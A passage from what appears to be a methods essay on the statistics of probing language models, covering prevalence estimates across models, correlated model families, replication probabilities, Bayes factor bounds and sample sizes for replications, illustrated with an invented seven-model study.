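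Suppose that half of all models have a six-point effect and the other half have none. A typical sample of seven, each tested on 1,000 independent prompts, would give t ≈ 2.3 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The average effect is three points, but no model has an effect of that size and half have none. Allefeld and colleagues also found in simulations that the t-test on accuracies was significant more often when brain responses differed more between people. An ordinary t-test on the size of a brain response is significant less often when responses differ more.

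The argument applies when a probe trains and tests on the same kind of prompt. A probe trained on geography and tested on history can have a true accuracy below 50% if the direction that separates true statements from false ones reverses between the two topics. A probe's true accuracy can also be lower than a word-count classifier's. In cases like these, a t-test across models does test an average that could be zero because positive and negative effects cancel.

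### Estimating prevalence

Allefeld and colleagues instead recommend estimating prevalence, the share of the population in which the effect is present. They suggest calling an effect "typical" if it is present in more than half of the population.

The simplest method is to count the models with a significant result, treating each of the seven as an independent draw from a wider population of models. The count gives a 95% interval for γ, the share of that population that would show a significant result. If all seven are significant, the lower end of the interval is the value of γ at which seven out of seven would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving γ⁷ = 0.025 gives 59%. If four of the seven are significant, the interval is 18% to 90%.

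Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose a version that allows for false positives. If a share γ of models would give a true positive and each test has a false-positive rate α, the chance that a randomly chosen model is significant is

θ = (1 − γ)α + γ.

With *k* significant results among *n* models, the best estimate is γ = (k/n − α)/(1 − α), or zero if that is negative. Their method starts by treating every value of γ as equally likely, then updates on the data. They report 96% intervals, partly to discourage readers from treating the edge of the interval as a significance test.

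| Significant models out of 7 | 95% interval from counting | Bayesian best estimate | Bayesian 96% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% to 90% | 55% | 20% to 85% |
| 5 | 29% to 96% | 70% | 33% to 94% |
| 6 | 42% to 99.6% | 85% | 48% to 99% |
| 7 | 59% to 100% | 100% | 65% to 100% |

The invented study has four significant results out of seven. If no model anywhere had the effect, the probability of four or more false positives would be only 0.0002. That is strong evidence against the global null, but the effect could still be present in a fifth of models or in nearly all of them. Even seven out of seven would be consistent with two models in five lacking the effect. To put the lower end of the counting interval above 90%, the researcher would need 36 detections out of 36.

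Small samples make it easy to overstate such results. Ince and colleagues write that two significant results out of five would be stronger evidence than a group t-test with p = 0.008, and give a p-value of 0.0012. But that is the probability of three or more false positives out of five. The probability of two or more is 0.023, which is larger than 0.008, so their comparison holds only if at least three results are significant.

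These methods estimate the share of models in which this test would detect an effect. If every model had a three-point effect, the test with 1,000 prompts would detect it in only about 60% of them. With 4,000 independent prompts, each test would have about 98% power, and all seven results would be significant about 90% of the time. In that case, the interval's lower limit would be 59% instead of 18%, even though the models had not changed.

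Allefeld and colleagues' own method avoids sorting models by significance. It uses the lowest of the seven accuracies, here model E's, whose p-value is 0.224. A model without the effect scores at least that high with probability 0.224. A model with the effect does so with a probability that nobody knows but that can't exceed 1. The chance that all seven score at least that high is therefore at most

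[(1 − γ) × 0.224 + γ]⁷.

This is below 0.05 for any γ under 0.55, so the researcher could claim with 95% confidence that more than 55% of models have the effect. No data from seven models could raise the bound above 0.05^(1/7), or 65%. (The figure of 59% comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

The bound assumes independent results. If the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the models share prompts, the bound falls from 55% to about 41%, and she could no longer call the effect typical. If she also allows for the 50 templates, it falls to about 7%. A bound that low shows little more than that the effect exists somewhere, and Stouffer's method didn't support even that claim with the same correlations.

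### Strong evidence in a few subjects

A small number of models isn't always a weakness. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends psychology experiments that take many measurements from a few people. Hermann Ebbinghaus found how memory fades with time by testing only himself, and the result has lasted for more than a century. Vision studies often report two or three observers, sometimes the researchers themselves, and Smith and Little see no sign that the field has an unusually bad replication problem. In such designs each person is a complete experiment, so a study of five people contains four replications.

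Smith and Little also object to the usual alternative, averaging over large samples, because researchers who do this say they are estimating something about a population but seldom define that population. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* similarly criticises psychology's reliance on undergraduates, and cites an argument that even tiny departures from random sampling can have arbitrarily large effects on a statistical analysis.

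This is encouraging for probing, because extra prompts usually cost less than extra people. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, say that prevalence methods apply to deep neural networks. They calculate that four significant results out of five and 22 out of 50 both give a lower bound on prevalence of about 25%.

In the vision studies, though, measurements are precise, observers differ little, and theories often predict the exact shape of a curve. The researcher in the invented study has a three-point effect that no theory predicted, and she can't distinguish it from zero in three of her models. Smith and Little's argument supports testing seven models very thoroughly, but it doesn't support trusting seven weak results just because the study was small.

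### Related models

All the prevalence calculations treat models as independent draws, but models are often related. Different developers train on much of the same internet text. They also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and release families of models that share a design and most of their training data. If an effect depends on some peculiarity of that shared background, it will appear in all the related models.

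The effective number of models has the same form as the effective number of prompts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated attempts at a problem. For *n* models whose true effects have an average correlation of ρ with one another,

effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Seven models with ρ = 0.5 again count as 1.75 independent ones. Here the correlation is between the models' true effects, not the measurement errors from shared prompts, so it would remain even if she measured each effect perfectly.

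As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand models would count as fewer than two independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example from a study in which each model rated the same items repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, increasing the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

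Counting families is cruder but needs no estimate of ρ. If the researcher's seven models come from three families, a one-sided sign test on families can't give a p-value below (1/2)³ = 1/8, even if every model agrees. She would need at least five families to get below 0.05. The lower bound on prevalence also falls. If all three families show the effect, the lower end of the 95% interval is 29%, compared with 59% if all seven models show it and are independent.

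### How similar models are

Nobody has measured ρ for probing effects across a broad sample of models, but several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

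In the larger collection, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures. Seven leading models from seven companies are therefore less varied than they seem. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. In the smaller collection, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

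These figures reflect the questions as well as shared ancestry, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer that would attract even unrelated models. The problem is worse in *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*, which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and suggests shared training data as one cause. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so even independent forecasters would have correlated errors whenever an event surprised everyone.

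*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs (2026)* compares the answers of five models and finds a correlation of about 0.52. By the formula, the five are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But the calculation treats agreement on right answers as dependence, so five unrelated models that never made a mistake would have a correlation of 1.

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, used correlated errors to build a taxonomy of models. This is close to the family tree that Trott would like researchers to have, which would predict which pairs of models share a mechanism. Bradley's taxonomy can't yet do that, but the researcher could use it to check whether two of her seven models are near-copies.

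### Mixed-effects models and families

A mixed-effects model estimates several kinds of variation at once. The simplest useful version for the invented study gives each language model and each template a random intercept. It assumes that the seven language models' intercepts come from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation, σ_model, which adds to the uncertainty about an eighth model. A claim about the probe's lead over a word-count classifier would also need a random slope for each language model.

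Seven models give an imprecise estimate of σ_model. Even if the researcher knew all seven true effects exactly and their standard deviation was 1.5 points, the 95% interval for σ_model would run from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

Her actual position is worse, because she has only noisy measurements. They vary less than they would if their sampling errors were independent, so the software would probably estimate σ_model as zero and calculate the standard error as if every model had the same effect. But if the sampling errors correlate at 0.5, the data are compatible with a σ_model of up to about 2 points. With a σ_model that large, some models might have almost no effect and others more than six points. She should report that range along with the estimate of zero, and compare her test statistic with a t distribution for seven models (a two-sided cut-off of 2.45) instead of a normal distribution (1.96).

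A leave-one-family-out check tests whether the result depends on a single model family. Suppose A, B and C are three sizes of one family, D and E belong to a second, and F and G to a third. The average effect is 2.8 points across all seven models, 2.9 without the first family, 3.0 without the second and 2.7 without the third, so no single family is responsible for the result.

This check can reveal a fragile result, but passing it doesn't show that a fourth family would behave the same way. The three averages overlap heavily, and a quirk common to all three families would affect every average. For a more demanding check, the researcher could choose the best relative depth for a probe in two families, then test that depth in the third without searching again.

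### Eight models that rated their own states

Martorell and Bianchi compared probe scores with eight models' ratings of their own states (three sizes of LLaMA, four of Gemma and one of Qwen). The strength of the association depended on where the probe read. Among the positive and significant associations, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variation in ratings when it read the response before the rating question, and 13.6% when it read the start of the answer. Martorell and Bianchi therefore caution against using such ratings to measure a model's state before anyone asked about it.

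Their mixed-effects analysis has random intercepts for topics but gives each language model a fixed intercept and slope. They state that averages across the eight models describe these eight models. A p-value below 0.001 for such an average therefore supports a claim about new topics of a similar kind, but not about a ninth model.

How well the results support generalising to other models depends on whether one counts models or model families. For wellbeing, the association between the rating and the earlier probe score lay between 0.05 and 0.18 in all eight models. Any eight values in that range would give p < 0.01 in a t-test that treated the models as independent. But the models come from only three families, and a one-sided sign test on families gives p = 0.125. Models within a family aren't fully independent. Meta, for example, made the two smallest LLaMA models partly by pruning and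 distilling larger ones.

A single model can also strongly influence an average. The association for interest after the question averaged 0.27 over the eight models, but it was 0.88 in LLaMA 8B and averaged 0.18 in the other seven.

The study's results on model size amount to a leave-one-family-out check. The association after the question grew with size in LLaMA (p < 0.001 after correction) but not in Gemma (p = 0.80). Anyone who tested only LLaMA could have reported that larger models give better self-reports. In both families, ratings of different states became less correlated as size increased, but the change per doubling in size was more than twice as large in LLaMA. Martorell and Bianchi note that these trends depend on only three or four sizes per family.

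The eight models also shared an experimental setup. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in every conversation, and all the measurements used versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight. Neither a random intercept nor a leave-one-family-out check would show whether an effect depended on that setup.

### More prompts, more models or more families

Suppose the true effects of different models are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example on seeds. Suppose also that the prompts are independent of one another, and that the models' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the average effect is then:

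| Models | Prompts, shared by all models | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 1.32 |
| 14 | 1,000 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 1.02 |
| 7 | Unlimited | 0.57 |
| 14 | Unlimited | 0.40 |

With only 1,000 prompts, doubling the prompts helps about three times as much as doubling the models, because the flaws in the old prompts would also affect the new models' results. Once she has many thousands of prompts, she can improve the estimate only by adding models. Similarly, Ince and colleagues found in simulated studies of people that the estimated prevalence of detectable effects depended mainly on the number of trials per person, while the power of a t-test on the average depended mainly on the number of people.

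The table assumes unrelated models. If their true effects had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with unlimited prompts would be 1.13 points for seven models and 1.10 for 14, so doubling the number would achieve almost nothing. Which models she adds then matters more than how many. As an illustration, suppose true effects correlate at 0.8 within a family and 0.3 between families:

| Choice of seven models | Effective number |
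|---|---|
| Seven sizes of one family | 1.2 |
| Three, two and two sizes from three families | 2.0 |
| One model from each of seven families | 2.5 |

Li and Kim's study of grammaticality covers 25 models from five families. Nine of them are sizes of Pythia, so a plain average gives that family more than a third of the weight. If effects correlated at 0.8 within families and not at all between them, the plain average would be as precise as an average over 5.1 independent models. Averaging within each family first, then across the five, would raise this to 5.9. Li and Kim probed only models that preferred grammatical sentences more often than chance, so their conclusions apply to models that pass that test.

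Different sizes from one family are still the better choice for some questions, such as whether the effect grows with scale, because models from one developer have nearly the same training data and design. Seven models from seven companies would differ in so many ways that a researcher couldn't attribute a trend to size. A study with room for only seven models could use three sizes from each of two families and one model from a third, which is close to what Martorell and Bianchi did. This would test whether a trend with size appears in both of the first two families, but the evidence about models in general would come from only three families.

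## Estimating the chance of replication and planning the next study

Before the researcher tests more prompts or models, she can estimate how likely her present results are to recur. Suppose a probe scores 52.6% on 1,000 independent prompts, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and she tests it again on 1,000 new ones. If the probe's true accuracy is exactly 52.6%, the new score is as likely to fall below 52.6% as above it. Since the probe needs to score 52.6% to be significant, her chance of a second significant result is 50%.

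The epidemiologist Steven Goodman published this calculation in 1992 because many researchers assumed that a significant result was very likely to be significant again. For other results, the chance of replication is the area under the bell curve to the left of z − 1.645, where 1.645 is the z that a one-sided test requires. This chance is 69% for model A and 45% for model G.

The statistician Stephen Senn replied to Goodman in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* (2002). He accepted the arithmetic but considered the modest probability of replication "desirable", as Error Statistics' *Modest replication probabilities of p-values–desirable, not regrettable* (2025) recounts. If p = 0.05 made a second significant result nearly certain, a researcher could count the second experiment as evidence without running it. Senn added that if half the trials in a long series were significant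 at the 5% level, they would be convincing evidence that a treatment works.

The figure of 50% is still too optimistic for most research, because it takes the first estimate at face value. Gelman objected to this in an online discussion with Goodman, especially when a researcher has picked the estimate for being significant. A better calculation also uses what similar studies have found. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, did this with about 46,000 results from the Cochrane database of medical trials. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, did it for three other fields. The table gives the chance that a second study of the same size will be significant in the same direction, using two-sided tests:

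| p in the first study | Estimate at face value | Medical trials | Economics experiments | Psychology | Social science experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 44% | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 50% | 46% | 44% | 33% |

The last three columns are based on only 18, 73 and 21 studies. But when Vu and Faridani compared their predictions with 70 actual replications, the predictions did slightly better than markets in which academics bet on the outcomes.

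Vu and Faridani attribute the low figures to low power. Many true effects are small compared with their standard errors, and a small effect reaches p = 0.05 only if chance makes the estimate larger, which probably won't happen again in the second study. Publication bias doesn't explain the figures, because a journal that rejects non-significant results treats all results with p = 0.05 alike. This changes how many of them appear in print but not the share that would replicate.

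### Why significant estimates are too large

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 51%, one point above chance. With 1,000 prompts, the test's power is about 16%. To be significant, the probe must score at least 52.6%, which overstates the true effect by a factor of more than 2.5. The significant scores average about 53.4%, or 3.4 times the true effect. A researcher who reports only significant results will therefore overstate this effect.

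Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (for magnitude) error. They calculate a ratio of only 1.12 for a two-sided test with 80% power. Exaggeration starts to cause problems when power falls below 50%, and a test has just 17% power to detect a true effect of one standard error.

Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48% (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so a difference had to be at least 6.5 points to be significant. Other research on the sex ratio of births had found differences of around one point or less in most circumstances. If the true difference were one point, a significant estimate would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

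The invented study shows a mild version of this. The four significant models (A, B, D and F) average 3.55 points above chance, while all seven average 2.84. If the researcher had published only those four, her reported average effect would have been a quarter larger.

Daniel Lakens and colleagues argue that exaggeration ratios don't help researchers design or interpret studies. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Lakens recommends instead teaching researchers about the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant. Gelman replies on the same page that he still recommends the ratios for regular use, particularly where researchers select results by significance. For a probe tested on 1,000 prompts, the critical effect size is 2.6 points. Researchers get nearly the same warning about exaggeration from it, and they can calculate it without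 guessing the true effect.

### Shrinking model F

Model F's score of 54.1% is the highest of seven, so it probably owes something to luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average of the group:

shrunken effect = average + w × (own effect − average), where w = σ²_model/(σ²_model + σ²_sampling).

Here σ_model is the standard deviation of the true effects across models, and σ_sampling is the standard error of one score, 1.58 points. If models really differ a lot, w is close to 1 and F keeps most of its lead, but w is close to 0 if the differences are mostly noise.

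The seven effects vary less than they would from independent sampling errors alone, so the best estimate of σ_model is again zero. This makes w zero and shrinks the estimate for F to the average of 52.8%. F's observed accuracy is only 1.3 points above that average. If all seven models had the same true accuracy, the highest-scoring one would exceed the average by about 2.1 points by chance, or 1.5 if their sampling errors had a correlation of 0.5.

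The estimate of zero is itself uncertain, so the table includes an intermediate case in which σ_model is 1.5 points. It shows F's chance of reaching p < 0.05 again on 1,000 new independent prompts:

| Assumption about model F | True accuracy | Chance of repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score is exactly right | 54.1% | 83% |
| Partial shrinkage | 53.4% | 70% |
| Full shrinkage to the average of the seven models | 52.8% | 56% |
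| The average is also too high | 51.0% | 16% |

Shrinkage can't correct an error that all seven scores share, such as an easy set of prompts. The average would also be too high if the researcher wrote up the study only because the results looked good. If the new prompts again come from 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template, F's chance of replicating falls from 83% to 45% if its true score equals its observed score, and from 56% to 28% if its true score equals the average.

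If every model had a true accuracy of 52.8%, about four of the seven results should be significant, so the three nonsignificant results are no evidence that C, E and G lack the effect. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth, in an abstract that Gelman reproduces, note that two studies of a real effect will disagree about significance a third of the time even when each has 80% power. At 56% power, they disagree about half the time.

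### Converting p-values into odds

A Bayes factor measures evidence as the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there isn't. Multiplying the prior odds of an effect by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data, so a Bayes factor of 5 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 5 to 9.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, explain why p = 0.05 can't be strong evidence of an effect. Two-sided p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05 1% of the time when there is no effect, and at most 3.7% of the time when there is one. The 3.7% limit holds for any effect size, because small effects mostly produce larger p-values and big effects mostly produce smaller ones. A p-value in that range therefore favours an effect by at most 3.7 to 1.

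They also give a simple formula for a somewhat stricter limit. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) sets out its assumptions. Under the null hypothesis, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere. If there is an effect, small p-values are more likely, and the formula assumes that their density is ξp^(ξ−1) for some ξ between 0 and 1. The value of ξ that most favours an effect is −1/ln p. Substituting it gives

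largest Bayes factor = 1/(−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e ≈ 0.37.

This upper bound on the Bayes factor is about 2.5 for p = 0.05 and about 8 for p = 0.01. For model A, with p = 0.0158, it is 5.6. If the researcher gave an effect a 10% chance beforehand, her odds rise from 1:9 to at most 5.6:9, or a probability of at most 38%.

| Model | One-sided p | Largest Bayes factor | Highest probability from a prior of 10% | Highest probability from a prior of 50% |
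|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0048 | 14.4 | 61% | 93% |
| D | 0.0081 | 9.4 | 51% | 90% |
| A | 0.0158 | 5.6 | 38% | 85% |
| B | 0.0333 | 3.2 | 27% | 76% |
| G | 0.0645 | 2.1 | 19% | 68% |
| C | 0.0921 | 1.7 | 16% | 63% |
| E | 0.2239 | 1.1 | 11% | 52% |

The prior matters as much as the data here. A prior of 10% might suit an obscure label that nobody has probed, while 50% would be low for something as well studied as grammaticality. The table also treats the prompts as independent, but once the researcher allows for the 50 templates, F's p-value is 0.064 and its largest Bayes factor is about 2.

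This limit depends on which effects count as plausible. If a theory had predicted exactly 53.4% for model A, the Bayes factor would be about 10. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) cites a limit by Held and Ott that assumes a different density and is 7.55 to 1 at p = 0.05. The formula is also designed for two-sided p-values. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) reports that one-sided tests can exceed its limit, though usually not by much. With model A's two-sided p-value, the formula would give a limit of only 3.4.

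Sellke and colleagues restrict the formula to precise null hypotheses, where the effect is either zero or too small to distinguish from zero. As a guide, the effect should be less than a quarter of the standard error. With 1,000 prompts, that limit is 0.4 points. If the researcher regards anything below one point as negligible, her null hypothesis is too broad for the formula, and a larger sample widens the gap because it lowers the limit.

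The formula also fails for the sign test, because it assumes that p can take any value between 0 and 1. With seven models the smallest possible p-value is 1/128, for which the formula gives 9.7. But seven positive results out of seven have a probability of 1/128 under the null hypothesis and could be nearly certain if there is an effect, so the Bayes factor could approach 128. If we assume that, when there is an effect, a probe's chance of scoring above 50% is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, the probability of seven out of seven is about 0.249 and the Bayes factor is 0.249 × 128 ≈ 32.

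That would raise a prior probability of 10% to 78%, but only if the models' results are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability of seven out of seven under the null hypothesis is 1/8, so no alternative could produce a Bayes factor above 8.

### Base rates and their critics

In 2005 John Ioannidis applied similar reasoning to whole fields of research and concluded that most published findings are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real. With 56% power they detect 56 of the real effects, and at the 5% level they also get 45 false positives from the other 900, so about 55% of their significant results are real. With 16% power they detect only 16 real effects, and the share falls to 26%.

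This is a useful warning for anyone who probes for hundreds of labels and reports the ones that work. But the calculation assumes that each effect is either absent or present, and that studies have the same power to detect every real effect. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, reject both assumptions. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, and that no data can distinguish zero from a tiny effect. Researchers also can't design studies to have 80% power for every real effect, because they don't know how large the effects are. In practice, power varies continuously from 5% to 100%.

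They propose asking instead whether a result has the right sign. They collected about 180,000 studies from 16 sources in fields including medicine, economics and psychology. For a result at p = 0.05, the estimated chance of a significant replication was 30% to 44%, depending on the source, while the estimated chance that the sign was correct was 81% to 97%. They conclude that a field can have a low replication rate even though most of its significant findings have the right sign.

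The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same literature. Vu and Faridani cite Kevin Lang's estimate that 65% of narrow rejections of the null hypothesis in economics are false. Van Zwet and colleagues, whose 16 sources include Lang's collection, estimate that 96% of results at p = 0.05 have the correct sign. Lang's method may treat an effect as zero when van Zwet and colleagues would count it as a tiny effect with the correct sign.

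The first part of their criticism is persuasive for probes. A true accuracy of exactly 50% is unlikely, because almost any accidental difference in wording between true and false statements gives a probe some information. Their optimism about signs helps much less, because a probe trained and tested on the same kind of prompt can't have a true accuracy below 50%. The researcher already knows the sign and needs to know whether the effect is large enough to matter. She would learn something from a correct sign if she were comparing the probe with a word-count classifier, since either could be better.

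### Replication rates in other sciences

The largest recent test of replication in the social sciences is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). It was part of a programme of 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Teams tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Of these, 151 claims (55.1%) were significant again in the same direction, and 24 were significant in the opposite direction. The success rate depends on the unit of observation, falling to 49.3% when each paper is counted once.

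The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples don't explain the failures, because the replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects. But a study with 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 may have far less power to detect the smaller true correlation.

The replication rate depends heavily on how success is defined, and thirteen criteria gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from combining the original data with the new data, which favours success because every original result was positive. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call the main figure low without saying what rate would be acceptable. This objection is fair, but the fall in effect size would be a concern at any target rate.

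Replication results in psychology have been worse. Van Zwet and colleagues report that 35% of 97 replications in the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project were significant. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* reports an average of 36.7% across replication projects in psychology, but notes that researchers didn't choose the studies to be representative. Studies with larger effects replicated more often, while the original sample size made no detectable difference.

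Applying any of these rates directly to language models would be a mistake, because the 2026 project covered only human data, and the typical size of a probing effect relative to its standard error may be quite different from that in psychology. A probe that detects a wording cue could also replicate every time if the researcher writes her new prompts in the same way, so a high replication rate in probing would be less reassuring than it sounds. The more transferable lesson is to expect the second estimate to be smaller than the first.

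### How many prompts a replication needs

For a probe compared with guessing, the number of independent prompts needed is

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.84)²/δ²,

where δ is the true effect as a proportion, 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test, and 0.84 comes from the target of 80% power. Because δ is squared, halving the assumed effect quadruples the number of prompts.

| Assumed true accuracy | Reason for choosing it | Prompts per model |
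|---|---|---|
| 54.1% | Model F's own score | 920 |
| 52.8% | Average of the seven models | 1,900 |
| 52.1% | Average effect reduced by a quarter | 3,400 |
| 51.4% | Average effect reduced by half | 7,650 |
| 51.0% | Smallest effect she cares about | 15,500 |

Planning from F's own score is the choice most likely to produce a failed replication of a real effect. Her original 1,000 prompts would then seem to be enough, but *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) warns that a replication of the original size can have far too little power even when the first estimate was correct.

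Many replication teams therefore plan for a smaller effect than the original study found. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* notes that some projects reduce the original effect by 25% or 50%. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) suggests basing the reduction on knowledge of the subject and the original study's risk of bias. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* aimed for 90% power to detect two-thirds of the original effect, which made its samples 3.5 times as large as the originals on average.

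The psychologist Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach includes the simpler rule of using 2.5 times the original sample size. *Does learning more about others impact liking them?* multiplied the largest sample size its power calculations required by 2.5. For the invented study, 2,500 prompts would give 88% power if the true rate were 52.8%, but only 26% if it were 51%.

These rules differ so much because they make different assumptions about the first result. If a study found a two-sided p of 0.05 and a researcher treats its estimated effect as exact, she needs about twice the original sample to replicate it with 80% power. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) allows for uncertainty in the estimate and gives 3.7 times the original sample. Van Zwet and Goodman also account for how small most effects in medical trials are, and they arrive at 16 times.

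The numbers in the table are for independent prompts. With 20 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, she would need about 5,500 prompts from 280 templates to match 1,900 independent ones. If she wants to name individual models and uses Bonferroni's correction for seven tests, the number of independent prompts needed at 52.8% rises from 1,900 to about 3,350.

Even with 80% power in every model, all seven results would be significant only 21% of the time if they were independent, so she still shouldn't require a significant result in every model. A better primary test is of the average effect across models, with a standard error that accounts for shared templates.

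### What to change and what to keep fixed

The new prompts should come from new templates, preferably by a different writer who hasn't seen the first set. Changing only the names in the old templates would preserve any wording cues they contain. The word-count classifier should be tested on the same new prompts, since the original probes scored only 0.3 points higher than it on average.

The researcher should keep fixed everything that could be adjusted to improve the score. For models A to G, she can run the trained probes on the new prompts without changing their weights. A model from a new family needs its own probe, because its activations have different meanings and often a different length. To train that probe, she can use the same training prompts, token position, penalty on large weights, and layer as a fraction of the model's depth. If she searches for the best layer in each new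 model, she is running a new exploratory study.

She should also keep the replication on the old models separate from the extension to new ones. If the effect doesn't appear in model F on new templates, her original claim is in doubt. If it appears there but not in a new family, it may be real but limited to certain models. If her seven models come from three families, adding two more would give her five, the minimum for a sign test across families to reach p < 0.05.

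### Making a null result informative

A non-significant replication often barely changes the estimated chance that an effect is real. Vu and Faridani consider an economics experiment with p = 0.05 and estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size would lower this to 2%, while a failure would raise it only to 21%, because low power makes failure common even for real effects. They recommend the largest feasible sample, since it makes both outcomes more informative.

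To learn something from a failed replication, the researcher has to decide in advance on the smallest effect that matters for her purpose. Li and Kim's five-point standard would require about 620 independent prompts, but detecting an accuracy as low as 51% would require about 15,500.

An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is at least 51%, and she rejects this if the score is significantly lower. With 15,500 prompts, the standard error is 0.40 points, which allows three outcomes:

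| Score on 15,500 prompts | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 50.66% | The probe beats guessing |
| 50.34% to 50.66% | Inconclusive |
| Below 50.34% | Any effect is smaller than one point |

She has an 80% chance of the first outcome if the true accuracy is 51%, and the same chance of the third if it is 50%. With 1,900 prompts, the probe would have to score below 49.1% to rule out an accuracy of 51%, which would happen 22% of the time even if the true accuracy were 50%.

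Either the probe or the word-count classifier could be ahead, so comparing them takes two one-sided tests (TOST). One must rule out a lead of a point or more for the probe, and the other must rule out the same lead for the word-count classifier. If the two classifiers disagree on 30% of prompts, as in the invented data, she needs about 25,700 independent prompts for an 80% chance of passing both tests when there is no true difference. *The replication of equivalence studies* (2022) finds that replicating an equivalence result typically takes an even larger sample once the plan allows for uncertainty in the first estimate.

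If she can't write that many prompts, she can choose a wider margin. A three-point margin would require about 2,850 prompts, but passing the tests wouldn't rule out a two-point advantage.

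## What happened when findings were tried on more models

Researchers have retested claims about models' internal signals on new models, on new data and against better controls. Some effects disappeared, some shrank, and others recurred but turned out to mean something else.

### Syntax probes in 32 models

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe that uses a model's activations to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. If the probe finds the grammatical knowledge that a model uses, models that yield more accurate trees should also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025).

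Their grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences in 13 areas of grammar. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is paired with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The probes worked. Even in T5 3B, where most layers gave poor trees, the probe recovered more than 70% of the links at the best layer. But probe scores didn't significantly predict grammar scores across the 32 models (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998 for three kinds of probe).

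Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing fails to predict grammatical performance, which is a little stronger than their data support. The first p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.57. A study of 32 models has 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.48 or more. These figures also treat the models as independent, although the 32 include five Llama models and four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

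Two of the three probes predicted performance in one area, anaphor agreement (whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to). The p-values were 0.019 and 0.002 after Holm's correction for 13 areas. Correcting for the three kinds of probe as well would raise them to 0.057 and 0.006.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this result is spurious, because a control probe trained only to recover how similar words are in meaning also significantly predicted a grammar score. However, that score was for irregular word forms, not anaphor agreement. When they added the control probe's score to the anaphor analysis, the p-values rose only to 0.040 and 0.005. The control therefore shows that a probe can predict a grammar score by coincidence, but it doesn't explain the anaphor result. A better reason for doubt is that the models scored roughly 93% to 100% on anaphor agreement, which leaves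 little variation to predict.

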